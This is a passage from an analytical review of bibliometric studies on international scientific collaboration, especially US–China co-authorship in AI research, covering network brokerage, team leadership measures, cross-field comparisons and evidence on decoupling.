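|---|---|---|---|
| C's partners | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C's betweenness | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 |
| A's partners | 2 | 3 | 3 |
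| A's betweenness | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

A gains little from C's loss, because the new ties shorten routes and leave less for anyone to broker.

*Network Evolution and National Interests* (Wagner and Cai, 2026) found much the same pattern in science as a whole, using yearly networks built from 136.6 million OpenAlex publications dated 2001 to 2024.

| All fields, 2003 to 2024 | United States | Britain | China |
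|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible partners | Near the maximum throughout | Near the maximum throughout | 0.51 to 0.91 |
| Betweenness, ignoring the number of papers | 0.17 to 0.035 | 0.085 to 0.02 | Near zero throughout |
| Betweenness, weighted by papers | Above 0.90 throughout | About 0.10 in 2024 | Near zero to 0.10 |

Wagner and Cai interpret the American decline using the sociologist Ronald Burt's idea of a structural hole, a gap between two parties who share a contact but don't deal with each other. The shared contact, or broker, hears news from both sides early and has some control over what each learns about the other. Closure is a different advantage that comes from close, productive ties and doesn't depend on keeping others apart. They conclude that the United States lost brokerage but kept closure.

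Their figures allow a rough estimate of why the United States' betweenness fell. Global efficiency, the average of one divided by the number of steps between two countries, rose from about 0.60 to 0.77. If no two countries were more than two steps apart, the share of pairs with a direct tie rose from about 20% to 54%. Among pairs without a direct tie, the United States provided on average about 21% of the shortest routes in 2003 and 8% in 2024. Its betweenness therefore fell partly because fewer pairs lacked a direct tie, but mostly because more countries could link the pairs that did.

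The unweighted measure counts a single joint paper as a full tie. Large producers share papers with almost every country, so most of the pairs without a tie probably involve countries that publish little. One medical study with authors in 100 countries links 4,950 pairs, and could connect many that had no tie before. The fall in American betweenness is therefore weak evidence that the United States has changed how it works with Germany or Japan.

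The case for closure is less convincing. Weighted betweenness usually treats a tie with more papers as a shorter route. Suppose country C shares 1,000 papers with A and 500 with D, while A and D share 100. If a tie's length is one divided by its number of papers, the direct route from A to D is 0.01 long and the route through C is 0.003. C therefore keeps its weighted betweenness even though A and D collaborate directly. The measure still captures brokerage, but only along the busiest ties. A count of US papers with each partner would be better evidence of closure. When Wagner and Cai adjusted the weights in three other ways, including the Jaccard index and Salton's cosine, American betweenness fell relative to China's.

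They also report that the United States was on about 99% of the shortest paths between China and its collaborators in 2003 and 87% in 2024. The US share fell from roughly 90–95% to 70% for Britain and 78% for Germany. These must be weighted paths, since an unweighted shortest path between direct partners never passes through a third country. China's share of Germany's paths rose from about 2% to 6.5%, and nearly all of that increase came after 2017.

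China's growing participation in international papers helped predict later increases in the network's efficiency in most fields. Wagner and Cai found similar relationships for other major scientific countries, so this result doesn't show that China in particular caused the change.

In October 2026, *《自然》刊文称：中国科技崛起将改写全球创新格局* (刘, 2026) reported that Wagner had described China in *Nature* as a central hub, no longer at the edge of global collaboration. Wagner's own data support this in the sense that China has many partners and a growing volume of joint work, but not in the sense that other countries need China to reach each other.

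### Central in AI

American betweenness fell in all six fields that Wagner and Cai examined separately, and fastest in computer science and economics. But they excluded conference papers, so their computer science results are only a rough guide to AI.

Zhang and colleagues, who studied only AI, describe a Western-led network that had one pole in 2000–2009, with China emerging as a second pole in 2010–2016. They call this "asymmetric centrality", meaning that China publishes the most papers while the United States keeps its structural influence. This matches A and C in the five-country example.

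Wagner and Cai describe a network with many poles, which could be consistent with AI having only two. Science as a whole has many sizeable producers, with more than 70 countries each publishing over 5,000 scholarly articles in 2020, compared with 17 in 1980. AI output is more concentrated, and each of the ten largest country pairs on the National Science Board's map includes China or the United States.

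The Nature Index reached a similar conclusion about AI in 2024. Ling reported in *China is churning out AI research but ‘decoupled’ from global networks* that six of the ten fastest-rising institutions in AI from 2019 to 2023 were Chinese. But China had weaker international ties than the United States, Britain and Germany, even though Britain and Germany ranked only fourth and fifth by output. Wagner told Ling that politics was unlikely to be the main cause of China's weaker ties, because no country had formally banned collaboration in AI.

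"Decoupled" here means a low level of connection, not a decline in it. This is consistent with Hook's finding that China is the top AI partner of the other leading producers, since a country that publishes enough papers can be everyone's largest partner and still write most of its papers without foreign co-authors.

China's output grew further in the 2026 edition of the Nature Index. Yue and Guo (2026) reported in *China leads latest Nature Index rankings, highlighting growing scientific strength* that China ranked first in five of seven subject areas. In applied sciences, which the index covered for the first time, Chinese institutions took the top 31 places.

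These rankings use fractional counting, so China's score could rise even if its researchers became less connected. The rankings therefore don't update the finding about connections. *China's research ties weaken* (Chuang, 2026) describes Chinese research in general moving away from international collaboration, while Britain, Germany and the United States expanded theirs.

### Beijing as a hub

China looks much more central at the level of cities. Brookings published an account of research by AlShebli and colleagues, who assigned each of about 2.2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2019 to its last author's city. Beijing has published the most AI papers since 2002, and since 2007 its papers have also received the most citations within two years of publication.

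The study classes cities in America and Europe as Western and all others, including Sydney, as Eastern. It counts only the shortest paths between Eastern and Western cities. Beijing lies on far more of these paths than any other city, whether the cities are linked by citations, joint papers or researchers' moves.

The city study's result is consistent with China's near-zero betweenness among countries. The study covers AI alone and leaves out paths within the East or within the West, where a Western city would more likely be the go-between. It also treats each city separately. Much of China's AI research is in Beijing, while American research is spread over Stanford, Pittsburgh, Cambridge, Redmond and other places, so no American city has a position comparable to the whole country's.

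Some of Beijing's ties with the West may also be an artefact. Beijing is strongly linked to only a few Western cities, one of which is Redmond, where Microsoft has its headquarters. The study uses the same database as Tang and colleagues, so it may also have assigned papers from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory to Redmond.

Beijing's influence is smaller than its output suggests. AlShebli and colleagues compared each city's citations with the number expected if researchers cited papers at random. Researchers in Western cities cited papers from Beijing less than expected and papers from other Western cities more. Beijing's researchers favoured papers from both Eastern and Western cities. After adjustment for size, the most favoured cities were Mountain View, Stanford and Redmond.

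### Who leads joint teams

A country can have many foreign partners and still do mostly supporting work in its joint papers. In *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science*, Wu, Esposito and Evans (2024) therefore tried to identify the leaders of 5,966,623 papers published since 1990. Each paper had authors in exactly two of 13 regions, such as China and the United States.

Some journals print a statement of what each author did. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* used these statements to separate leading activities, such as conceiving, designing, supervising and writing, from supporting ones, such as collecting and analysing data. Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict who had led, using 90% of a set of nearly 84,000 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. The model uses nine features, including an author's career length, past papers, past citations and the rank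 of their institution. Anyone with a predicted probability above 0.65 counts as a leader and everyone else as a supporter.

They then calculated two measures. For US–China papers, for example, China's Lead Share is the percentage of leaders who work in China. Its Lead Premium is its Lead Share minus the percentage of supporters who work in China. If 450 of 1,000 leaders (45%) and 2,600 of 4,000 supporters (65%) work in China, its Lead Share is 45% and its Lead Premium is −20 percentage points.

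China's actual Lead Share with the United States rose from about 30% in 2010 to 45% in 2023. *Shifting power asymmetries in scientific teams reveal China's rising leadership* (2025), the journal version of the study, gives the same figures. The next table shows the 2024 version's projections of when China will draw level.

| Partner and field | Equal Lead Share | Equal Lead Premium |
|---|---|---|
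| United States, all fields | 2027–28 | After 2087 |
| EU with Norway and Switzerland, all fields | 2025–27 | 2051–2108 |
| United Kingdom, all fields | Reached in 2019 | 2032–36 |
| United States, 11 critical technologies combined | 2026–29 | After 2095 |

For AI, one of the 11 technologies, Wu and colleagues expect China's Lead Share to equal the American one before 2030.

The parity date for all fields comes from extending a straight line. China's share was rising by about 1.2 points a year, so it needed a little over four more years to gain the last five points. The ranges are narrow because they include uncertainty about where the line lies but leave out the chance that the trend will change. Forecasts for parity in mathematics, physics and engineering have already moved from between 2023 and 2026 in the 2024 version to 2031 in the journal version, according to Physics World's *Scientific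 collaborations increasingly more likely to be led by Chinese scientists*.

The AI forecast also covers an unusual selection of papers. It leaves out authors at companies and includes only journals with an impact factor of at least 1, so it probably misses most conference papers. Its search terms for AI include "regression", "clustering" and "navigation system", which also appear in much other research.

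The Lead Share seems a better guide than the Lead Premium to which country's scientists direct joint research, because adding supporting scientists can lower a country's Lead Premium. If Chinese professors added 400 of their students to the papers in the invented example, China's Lead Premium would fall from −20 to about −23 points without any change in who led the work. Wu and colleagues take the distant dates for the Lead Premium as a sign that China struggles to turn supporting scientists into leaders, but the dates could also reflect China's large number of scientists, which they acknowledge helps its Lead Share and hurts its Lead Premium.

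### Author order or inferred roles

Author order is a simpler way to find leaders, since the person who did most of the work is often listed first and the head of the group last. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that Chinese researchers were first authors on more than 75% of US–China AI papers after 2018 and last authors on between 40% and 45%.

China therefore leads on these papers if the first author is counted as the leader, but trails if the last author is. A plausible reason is that many of the papers pair a junior researcher from a Chinese university with a senior one in the United States. If so, the first-author figure mainly shows who carried out the research, and the last-author figure who supervised it.

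*Characterizing Research Leadership on Geographical Weighted Collaboration Network* (2020) identifies research leadership by corresponding author. It assigns each paper one unit of leadership, which flows from the corresponding author's institution to the other institutions on the paper. This gives ties a direction, so an analyst can distinguish an institution that often leads its partners from one that often follows them.

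The same idea can apply to countries. *The generation mechanism of research leadership in international collaboration based on GERGM* (2024) uses a generalised exponential random graph model, a statistical model of networks whose ties vary in strength, to examine how leadership arises in international AI research. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) credits Cai and colleagues (2024) with the view that the division of leadership in China–US papers decisively influences how AI technology spreads. Bylines are weak evidence for that view, since companies and engineers can use a published method regardless of who led the paper.

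Wu and colleagues left author order out of their model because they consider it unreliable for international papers. One problem is that some teams list names alphabetically. Many common Chinese surnames, such as Wang, Xu, Yang, Zhang and Zhou, come near the end of the alphabet, so a count of last authors would credit China with leadership that its researchers may not have had.

When they tested their model on papers it had not seen, about three in ten of the people it classified as leaders had not reported leading work, and it missed about three in ten of those who had. These errors matter less if they are equally common in both countries. A more serious concern is that most of the model's features measure seniority and prestige. As Chinese scientists gain experience and citations, and their universities rise in the rankings, the model will classify more of them as leaders even if the division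 of work within teams stays the same. This could explain some of the rise from 30% to 45%.

Neither method is clearly better for AI. Author order records a decision by the team, but its meaning varies between fields and groups. The inferred roles use one definition throughout, but the model learned it from general science journals, not AI papers. Contribution statements from a large sample of US–China AI papers would be better evidence than either, and could also show how often the two sides share the lead.

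Scientists can also lead by choosing subjects that others later take up. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) analysed tens of millions of articles published since 1990 across all fields. It found that China took the lead in emerging areas about a decade ago, before it led in volume, but still lagged in work that turned science in unexpected directions. A country could therefore lead many joint teams that work mostly on questions first raised elsewhere.

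## AI compared with other fields

Okamura applied the same methods to 15 disciplines, ranging from particle physics to marine engineering. His results can help show whether China's rise, its low collaboration rate and its position beside the United States in the clustering tree are specific to AI or typical of any large field. He defined each discipline by OpenAlex's subject tags, as he did for AI, so a work with several tags can count in more than one discipline.

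### Growth and collaboration rates

By Okamura's counts, China overtook the United States in AI around 2020 and in quantum science and biotechnology by 2021. China's output grew dramatically in all 15 disciplines over the previous two decades, so its growth in AI is part of a wider change. It is harder to tell whether China took the lead in AI before or after it led in science as a whole. Ganguli and MacGarvie (2025), in *Science Without Borders?*, date its lead in all scientific publications to 2016. That is earlier than Okamura's date for AI, but in Hung's data, China was already ahead in AI by 2006.

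Countries also rank similarly by collaboration rate across fields. In the other 14 disciplines, as in AI, the leading European countries generally had higher rates than the United States, and China and India had notably low rates.

The disciplines differ more. Particle physics and astronomy had high collaboration rates throughout the half-century, while the rate in quantum science became comparatively high only recently. In particle physics, Switzerland ranks 12th by output but consistently has the highest collaboration rate. Okamura attributes this to CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva where physicists from many countries share accelerators.

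AI looks fairly ordinary compared with science as a whole. The table combines figures cited by Wagner and Cai with those that Tang and colleagues found for AI.

| Share of papers that are international | Early figure | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, Web of Science | 4% (1980) | 27% (2020) |
| AI papers with more than one author, Microsoft Academic Graph | 4.8% (1978) | 22.8% (2019) |

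The share of AI papers with international co-authors started at about the same level as the share in other fields and ended slightly lower. The true gap is probably a little larger, because Tang and colleagues left out single-author papers, which are almost never international.

The gap is wider in India. According to Ganguli and MacGarvie, 24% of Indian publications in all fields had a foreign co-author in 2023, whereas Boothby and Schneider found a rate of only 10% for Indian AI papers in 2017–2022. Both rates are for the same country, so the size of its research community can't easily explain the difference.

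### Numbers of clusters

The table gives the number of clusters that Okamura found in AI and six other disciplines, and the average of all 15.

| Discipline | 1971–1990 | 1991–2000 | 2001–2010 | 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Quantum science | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Biotechnology | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Particle physics | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Astronomy | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Condensed matter physics | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
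| Environmental engineering | 5 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Average of all 15 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

AI had the fewest clusters of any discipline in the first period but was at the median by the last. It gained three clusters, and only environmental engineering gained as many. Much of AI's increase came in the 2010s, when the number of clusters rose in 11 of the 15 disciplines, so something other than the politics or technology of AI probably contributed.

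The number of clusters can be low either because countries share almost no papers or because they all work together about equally. In both cases, the countries all join below the cut. Suppose 30 countries each write 100 papers alone, and all 30 co-author another five. Only five of the 3,005 papers are international, but every pair of countries has an affinity of 0.024, and all 30 form one cluster.

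AI's four clusters in the early periods are probably closer to the first case, and astronomy's four or five clusters since 2001 are probably closer to the second. We therefore can't tell from the number of clusters which field is more international.

### The "Shrinking World"

To compare fields, Okamura prefers the average of −ln(h₀ − h), where h is a coupling height and h₀ is a constant. He calls this average International Coupling Distance (ICD) and calculated it for each discipline in ten five-year periods from 1971 to 2020. The logarithm spreads out heights close to h₀. If h₀ is 1 and two single countries join, 1 − h is their affinity. An affinity of 0.05 then gives a value of 3.0 to be averaged, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Halving an affinity always adds about 0.7 to this value.

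The index fell unevenly over the half-century, and Okamura calls this a "Shrinking World" of research collaboration. It stayed relatively high for AI, meaning that the field's leading countries were far apart, and was low for particle physics, astronomy and nuclear engineering.

Okamura gives h₀ as 1, which makes the formula undefined for heights above 1, and this problem isn't limited to AI. His cluster counts imply that 308 of the 1,740 joinings in his 60 published trees, or about 18%, are at or above the cut of 1.005. The trees behind the index cover shorter periods but use the same method, so they should have the same problem. The 2022 and 2023 versions of his supplement both give the two incompatible values without explaining them.

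The value of 1 may come from another formula in the same paper. To plot the distance D between two countries, Okamura rescales it as −ln(1 − D), which works because a co-authorship distance can't exceed 1. For the index, he may have used a larger constant in practice. Alternatively, the tall joinings may have dropped out of the calculation, because Stata, the statistics program he used to draw the graphs, returns a missing value for the logarithm of a negative number and leaves missing values out of averages.

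The choice could change the direction of the trend. In an invented example, ten countries form two groups of five, with an affinity of 0.03 between countries in the same group and 0.01 between countries in different groups. Every affinity then doubles.

| Treatment of heights above 1 | ICD before | ICD after |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, with h₀ = 1 | 3.51 | 2.81 |
| Included, with h₀ = 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
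| Included, with h₀ = 1.13 | 1.93 | 2.09 |

When the constant is only slightly above the largest height, the index rises even though every pair of countries collaborates more. This happens because the two groups have become more close-knit, which raises the height at which they join, and the logarithm magnifies that one height.

The overall decline is probably still real. Okamura reports that it also appears when he uses the median instead of the mean. A tree of 30 countries has 29 joinings, and none of his published trees has more than eight at or above 1.005, so the median should be among the lower joinings and depend little on how he treated the tall ones. Collaboration rates also rose in every discipline.

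AI's position relative to other fields is less certain, because changing the index's constant could change the order of the disciplines. Recalculating the index from the public data with several constants would show whether AI remains far from the other fields.

### Why AI's leading countries might be far apart

Okamura suggests that AI has a high index because its researchers tend to work independently and don't need to collaborate across borders. In particle physics and astronomy, by contrast, a country can rarely carry out a large project alone.

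A study by Freeman, Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff (2015), described by Ganguli and MacGarvie, supports the second half of this explanation. It compared papers by US authors in particle physics, nanotechnology and biotechnology. By 2010, almost half of the particle physics papers had international teams, while most papers in the other two fields had only US authors. Freeman and colleagues cite accelerators and other equipment found at only a few sites as a reason for the difference.

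The need for shared accelerators explains why countries are close in particle physics better than it explains why they are far apart in AI, since most work in biotechnology and pure mathematics doesn't need them either. The index also exaggerates the effect of large instruments, because a few papers with authors in 30 countries can make all 30 look closer, even if most of their scientists never work with a foreign colleague.

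Costly equipment doesn't always lead countries to work together either, and whether they share it seems to matter more than its price. In recent years the distance between the United States and China has been relatively large in aerospace, nuclear and marine engineering, which Okamura describes as massive and heavy research fields. It has been consistently small in condensed matter physics and particle physics.

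This could become important for AI because training the most advanced models now requires very expensive data centres. Ganguli and MacGarvie expect large-scale AI research to move towards larger and more international teams, as space exploration did. They also cite Chatterji and Murray (2025), who argue that the cost and complexity of technologies such as AI are leading governments to seek more control over them. Greater government control seems more likely while companies own most of the largest data centres, since a company has less reason than a physics laboratory to invite foreign users who publish their results.

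The size of the research communities in the United States and China helps explain the two countries' collaboration rates, but it can't directly explain much of the index. Each country enters the tree only once, so the two account for at most two of the 29 joinings in which a single country joins a cluster or another single country.

Their indirect effect may be larger, because a small producer always has a low affinity with a very large one. A field whose small producers work mainly with two very large ones will therefore have a high index, even if the small producers' papers are very international. AI seems to be such a field, since all ten of the largest country pairs on the National Science Board's map include China or the United States.

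Missing data may add to the distance. About 40% of recent works in AI and pure mathematics are not journal articles, and many are preprints. arXiv doesn't require authors to give an institutional address. Okamura excludes a work only if no author's country is known, so a paper by a Canadian and a French researcher counts as purely Canadian if the French address is missing. Fields with more missing addresses would therefore look less international than they are.

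Comparing AI with pure mathematics would help separate these explanations. Like AI, pure mathematics needs no large shared instrument and has many works outside journals. If concentration in two countries explains AI's index, and mathematics output is less concentrated, then mathematics should have a lower index. The version of Okamura's data that covers only journal articles could test how much preprints matter. On present evidence, concentration in two countries seems at least as good an explanation as the lack of a shared instrument.

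### Differences within AI

AI is itself a collection of fields with different research practices. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li and colleagues, May 2026) compares 106,622 full-length papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and mid-2024. It assigns each paper to a subfield by conference and takes the authors' countries from OpenAlex.

| Subfield | Conferences | Papers | International share of papers |
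|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | CVPR, ECCV, ICCV | 28,934 | 40.1% in 2020–24, after continuous growth |
| Web search and information retrieval | SIGIR, WWW | 23,025 | 38.0% in 2020–24, after continuous growth |
| General AI | AAAI, IJCAI | 24,248 | Peak of 36.3% in 2015–19 |
| Language processing | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL | 7,280 | 30.8% in 2020–24, up from 11.2% |
| Machine learning | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 23,135 | Sharp fall in 2020–24, to the lowest of the five |

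The paper counts for web search and language processing may have been swapped. To reach the 23,025 papers given for web search, the two web conferences would each have needed to accept about 460 full papers a year, far more than they did for most of the period.

Except in machine learning, these shares are higher than the 22.8% that Tang and colleagues found for AI in 2019, probably because the shares here come from leading conferences. Wagner and Cai cite earlier research that found elite researchers are more likely to work internationally. AI's low overall rate of international collaboration may therefore come mostly from the many papers published outside those conferences.

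Li and colleagues suggest that language researchers collaborate less across borders because they must adapt their work to several languages and overcome barriers to sharing data. This is plausible, but a need for speakers of several languages could equally encourage international teams.

Ties between the United States and China made up about 12.4% of all international ties in the five subfields in 2020–24. The share was about 15% in web search, the highest of the five, but only about 8% in machine learning. The US–China tie was the largest in every subfield except machine learning, where US ties with Britain and Germany were apparently stronger.

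The United States accounted for 34.6% of participation in international ties and China for 29.8%. If these percentages count each tie twice, once for each country in it, random pairing would make at least 21% of ties US–China. The actual share of 12.4% would then be well below chance, which agrees with Gallo and colleagues' result for AI as a whole.

### The fall in machine learning

Li and colleagues speculate that worsening relations between the United States and China caused the fall in machine learning's international share after 2020. As support, they cite the low share of US–China ties in the subfield and Stanford's 2023 AI Index, which reported that the number of US–China AI papers grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest growth since 2010.

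This explanation remains a conjecture, and the numbers fit it poorly. Slower growth in AI as a whole does not imply a fall in machine learning. The US–China tie is also too small a part of the total to explain a sharp fall unless researchers lost many ties with other countries as well. Suppose it had made up 15% of machine learning's international ties before 2020, as it now does in web search. A drop in that share to 8%, with all other ties unchanged, would have reduced the total by only about 8%.

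Incomplete data could produce a fall across all countries at once. Li and colleagues list the five most-cited papers in each subfield with the first author's institution, but the institution is missing for three papers, including the one on BERT, a language model from Google. Another entry places Sentence-BERT's first author at Ubiquitous Energy, an American solar technology company, instead of the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing Lab in Darmstadt, Germany. If OpenAlex has such gaps for some of the most famous papers in AI, it probably has many more for the rest.

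The study also found that machine learning had less collaboration with industry. It identified companies from the same address records, so missing addresses would lower both measures. Li and colleagues also collected papers through their DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign, but many papers from the leading machine learning conferences have none. The sample could have changed around 2020 if DOIs were assigned to a different mix of papers. Counting the papers without addresses in each year would show how much of the fall is real.

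Li and colleagues also calculated, for each paper, the share of author pairs whose members work in different countries. This second measure seems to show a wider decline, although team size complicates its interpretation. In most subfields the share peaked in 2010–14 and then fell, and in machine learning it was only about 5% in 2020–24. Li and colleagues again suggest reduced exchange between China and the United States as the main cause.

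Larger teams would lower the share of international author pairs even if nobody stopped working with foreign colleagues. In a team of three with one member abroad, two of the three pairs (67%) are international. In a team of five with one member abroad, four of the ten pairs (40%) are. The average number of authors on a general AI paper rose from 2.5 in 2000–04 to 4.5 in 2020–24. This probably explains why the share of international papers rose in computer vision and web search while the share of international author pairs fell.

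### Fragmentation across all of science

Although the co-authorship distances between countries are shrinking, countries could still be separating in another way. *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas* (Gates, Mane and Gao, 2024) examines whose research scientists cite, rather than whom they write papers with. It uses 57.6 million OpenAlex papers from all fields and 242 million citation relationships, and leaves out citations between papers that share an author or an institution.

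The measure ranks papers by how many citations they receive from one country within five years, then gives the probability that a random paper from a second country ranks above a random paper from anywhere else. A value of 0.5 means no preference. The score for US citations of Turkish papers, for example, was 0.39 in 2017, the last year the data could cover.

In that year, Gates and colleagues found 536 significantly positive citation preferences and 1,471 significantly negative ones among 17,030 possible relationships between countries. Researchers in 86 countries cited Chinese papers less than expected, the highest count for any country. Countries formed five communities based on these preferences. Negative preferences between communities had become much more common since 1990, especially between the Western and Asian communities.

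These preferences seem to affect the spread of ideas. Gates and colleagues traced 7,327 scientific terms that first appeared in a single country after 2000. After adjusting for factors such as population and wealth, they found that a term was more likely to reach countries with a positive preference for its country of origin, and less likely to reach those with a negative one. The data can't establish whether the preferences cause this difference.

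Some of the growing fragmentation may be a statistical artifact. The number of papers grew enormously after 1990, and with more papers, a small preference is more likely to pass a significance test. This would also explain why Gates and colleagues found that positive preferences became more common too. It explains less well why negative preferences concentrated between communities, so part of the pattern is probably real.

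Other evidence on science as a whole gives less cause for pessimism. *The geopolitics of knowledge* (2026) finds that researchers draw on more diverse sources than in the 1980s and that science has become less polarised. Wagner and Cai found that the number of communities in the co-authorship network rose and fell over 20 years, with no steady increase.

These findings can be compatible, because recognition can spread to more countries while researchers in one region still neglect work from another. Co-authorship can grow at the same time, since joint papers are a minority of most countries' output and scientists may still overlook the rest.

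## Whether US–China collaboration in AI has declined

Analysts often say that AI research in the United States and China is "decoupling", which can mean any of four things:

- Researchers in the two countries write fewer papers together than before.
- Joint papers make up a smaller share of one or both countries' output.
- The two countries' affinity has fallen.
- The number of joint papers has dropped further below the number expected by chance.

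Any of these four can be true while another is false. Times Higher Education reported in July 2025 that China was still the top AI research partner of the United States, which is compatible with all four.

The case that US–China collaboration in AI has declined rests on three claims: that collaboration weakened from about 2019, that China's growth alone doesn't explain the change, and that the weakening has continued since.

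### The turn in 2019

Okamura tracked the affinity between the United States and China over two decades in 15 disciplines, including AI. The affinity rose in all 15, then began to fall in most of them around 2019.

He plotted the United States and Japan for comparison. Their researchers also wrote more joint papers over the last decade of the data, but their affinity stayed almost flat in every discipline. The long rise in US–China affinity was therefore not common to every pair of large producers.

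The evidence that US–China collaboration has fallen in AI itself is weaker. Okamura gives no figure for US–China affinity in AI and doesn't name the disciplines in which affinity did not decline. His data end in 2021, so they cover at most two years of the fall he describes.

Other figures suggest that affinity fell in AI too. Affinity falls whenever joint papers grow more slowly than the two countries' combined output. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, US–China AI papers increased by 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, while the world's AI journal articles increased by 14.8%. Conference papers had been falling since 2019, but journals published about 60% of all AI work in 2021. Unless American and Chinese output grew much more slowly than the world's, affinity in AI fell that year.

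Kitajima and Okamura found a similar turn in science as a whole. They measured co-authorship distance in 19 broad disciplines, including computer science. The distance between the United States and China shrank quickly from the start of the century, especially in the early 2010s. Since 2019 it has widened or stayed about the same, with the clearest reversal in the natural sciences.

They also drew three scenarios up to 2030. In one, the distance grows as fast as it once shrank. In another, it grows more slowly, and in the third, it soon starts shrinking again. These scenarios rest on assumptions, and two or three years of data can't show which is most likely.

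### What China's growth does to the ratio

Affinity can fall even when the number of joint papers does not. Suppose the United States and China each publish 100,000 AI papers a year, 10,000 of them jointly. If Chinese researchers then write another 50,000 papers without foreign co-authors, affinity falls because the same 10,000 joint papers are a smaller share of China's output.

| | Before | After | Change |
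|---|---|---|---|
| US papers | 100,000 | 100,000 | None |
| Chinese papers | 100,000 | 150,000 | +50% |
| Joint papers | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| Joint papers as a share of US papers | 10% | 10% | None |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 10% | 6.7% | −33% |
| Affinity | 0.053 | 0.042 | −21% |

If China adds only domestic papers and the number of joint US–China papers stays at 10,000, affinity falls by 21%. To keep affinity level, researchers would have to write 12,500 joint papers, 25% more. A measure that compares co-authorship with chance using only international ties would not change, because the new Chinese papers are all domestic.

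The effect could be large in AI. By Hung's count, China's share of the world's AI publications rose from 20.6% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025, while the US share fell from 18.5% to 12.0%. If US–China papers had stayed at 2% of the world total throughout, affinity would have fallen by about 19%, but joint papers would have risen from about 11% of American output to 17%. American researchers might then have felt that they were working more closely with China, even though affinity had fallen.

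Okamura's counts of Chinese works dipped between about 2011 and 2016. The dip and recovery could also partly explain why US–China affinity rose steeply in the early 2010s and later fell. If Chinese output in the example fell from 100,000 to 70,000 papers and joint papers stayed at 10,000, affinity would rise by 19%.

*The Securitization of Science* (2026) attributes much of the recent change to growing research capacity within China. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of China's publications with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 Scopus subject categories that could be analysed, including drops of 2.7 percentage points in engineering, 11.5 in neuroscience and 17.3 in psychology. The paper argues that restrictions aimed at sensitive fields can't easily explain a decline across all these categories, whereas growing domestic capacity can.

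This is a good argument against field-specific policies as the main cause, especially since engineering has more military uses than psychology but its share fell much less. It is a weaker argument against general causes other than growth, because the pandemic or a wider reluctance to work with foreigners could also have lowered the share in every field.

The best test of the arithmetic explanation is to look at China's other partners, since growth in Chinese output should lower its affinity with all of them. The effect should be larger for smaller countries. If a country with 25,000 papers shares 2,500 with China, and China's output grows from 100,000 to 150,000 papers while the number of joint papers stays the same, their affinity falls by 29%. Their joint papers would have to increase by 40% to keep it level.

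Kitajima and Okamura found no such divergence between China and the EU, the UK or Japan. China's joint papers with these partners must therefore have grown fast enough to offset China's growth, while US–China papers grew too slowly to do so. The arithmetic effect of China's growth is thus unlikely to explain the whole change in science. Another explanation may be that US–China collaboration was already well developed, while China's other partnerships had more room to grow.

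Nobody seems to have published the same test for AI alone. The share of American AI papers with a Chinese co-author would be especially useful, because it doesn't fall when China publishes more domestic papers. Okamura's data are public and should be enough to calculate it up to 2021.

Measures that adjust for size suggest that US–China collaboration may have begun to weaken in relative terms well before 2019. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate which countries favour each other as partners across disciplines. It finds that the United States and China have almost no preference for each other, and that this preference has decreased further since 2015. In AI, Gallo and colleagues found that collaboration between the two countries had been falling further below the level expected by chance since the 2000s,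 although their method can produce such a shortfall when a country grows.

### Joint AI papers up to 2021

The longest published time series on co-authored US–China AI papers comes from Stanford's AI Index, which used whole counting and data from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Two successive editions gave different accounts of the same year.

| | 2022 edition | 2023 edition |
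|---|---|---|
| US–China AI papers in 2021 | 9,660 | 10,470 |
| US–UK AI papers in 2021 | 3,560 | 4,040 |
| Growth in US–China papers since 2010 | Fivefold | About fourfold |
| Latest change in US–China papers | Slight fall | 2.1% rise |

The South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* reported the 2022 edition's figure as a fall from above 10,000 the year before. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) more cautiously described a slight decline from a peak in 2019 and noted similar declines between most other countries. Raymond Perrault, co-chair of the Index's steering committee, said it was unclear whether the cause was late data, a temporary disruption or something more fundamental.

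Late data now seems the best explanation for the low first count of US–China papers in 2021. The 2023 edition's figures imply about 10,250 joint papers for 2020, close to the figure published a year earlier, but its count for 2021 is 8% higher than the first count. The 2021 count of US–UK papers rose by 13%. The 2023 edition also added Chinese-language papers, but that should have raised the 2020 count as well.

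Even so, the 2.1% increase was the smallest since 2010. ETO, which belongs to the same Georgetown center, found a rise of about 3% for the same year. It contrasted this with a Japanese government analysis of all fields, which found that US–China papers fell by 5% in 2021, their first drop in 28 years, while international papers overall rose by 7%. US–China collaboration therefore fared better in AI than in science as a whole, at least by number of papers.

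On the best available counts, American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together in 2021 than in any earlier year. This rules out the simplest version of the decoupling claim, that the number of joint papers had fallen by 2021. The two AI figures draw on largely the same data, so their agreement adds little support for either one.

### After 2021

The AI Index series can't show what happened next, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives each country's share of publications but no count of US–China papers. A new count would not be directly comparable with the old one anyway, since the Index has switched to the OpenAlex database and now covers only English-language AI papers within computer science. It counts 258,000 of these worldwide for 2024, compared with 496,000 publications for 2021 under the old method.

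Missing addresses would be a further problem. The share of AI publications with no known country jumped to 39% in 2024. That year, the US share of publications fell by three percentage points, although its share of citations hardly changed. Gaps in the records probably caused part of that fall and would affect joint papers even more.

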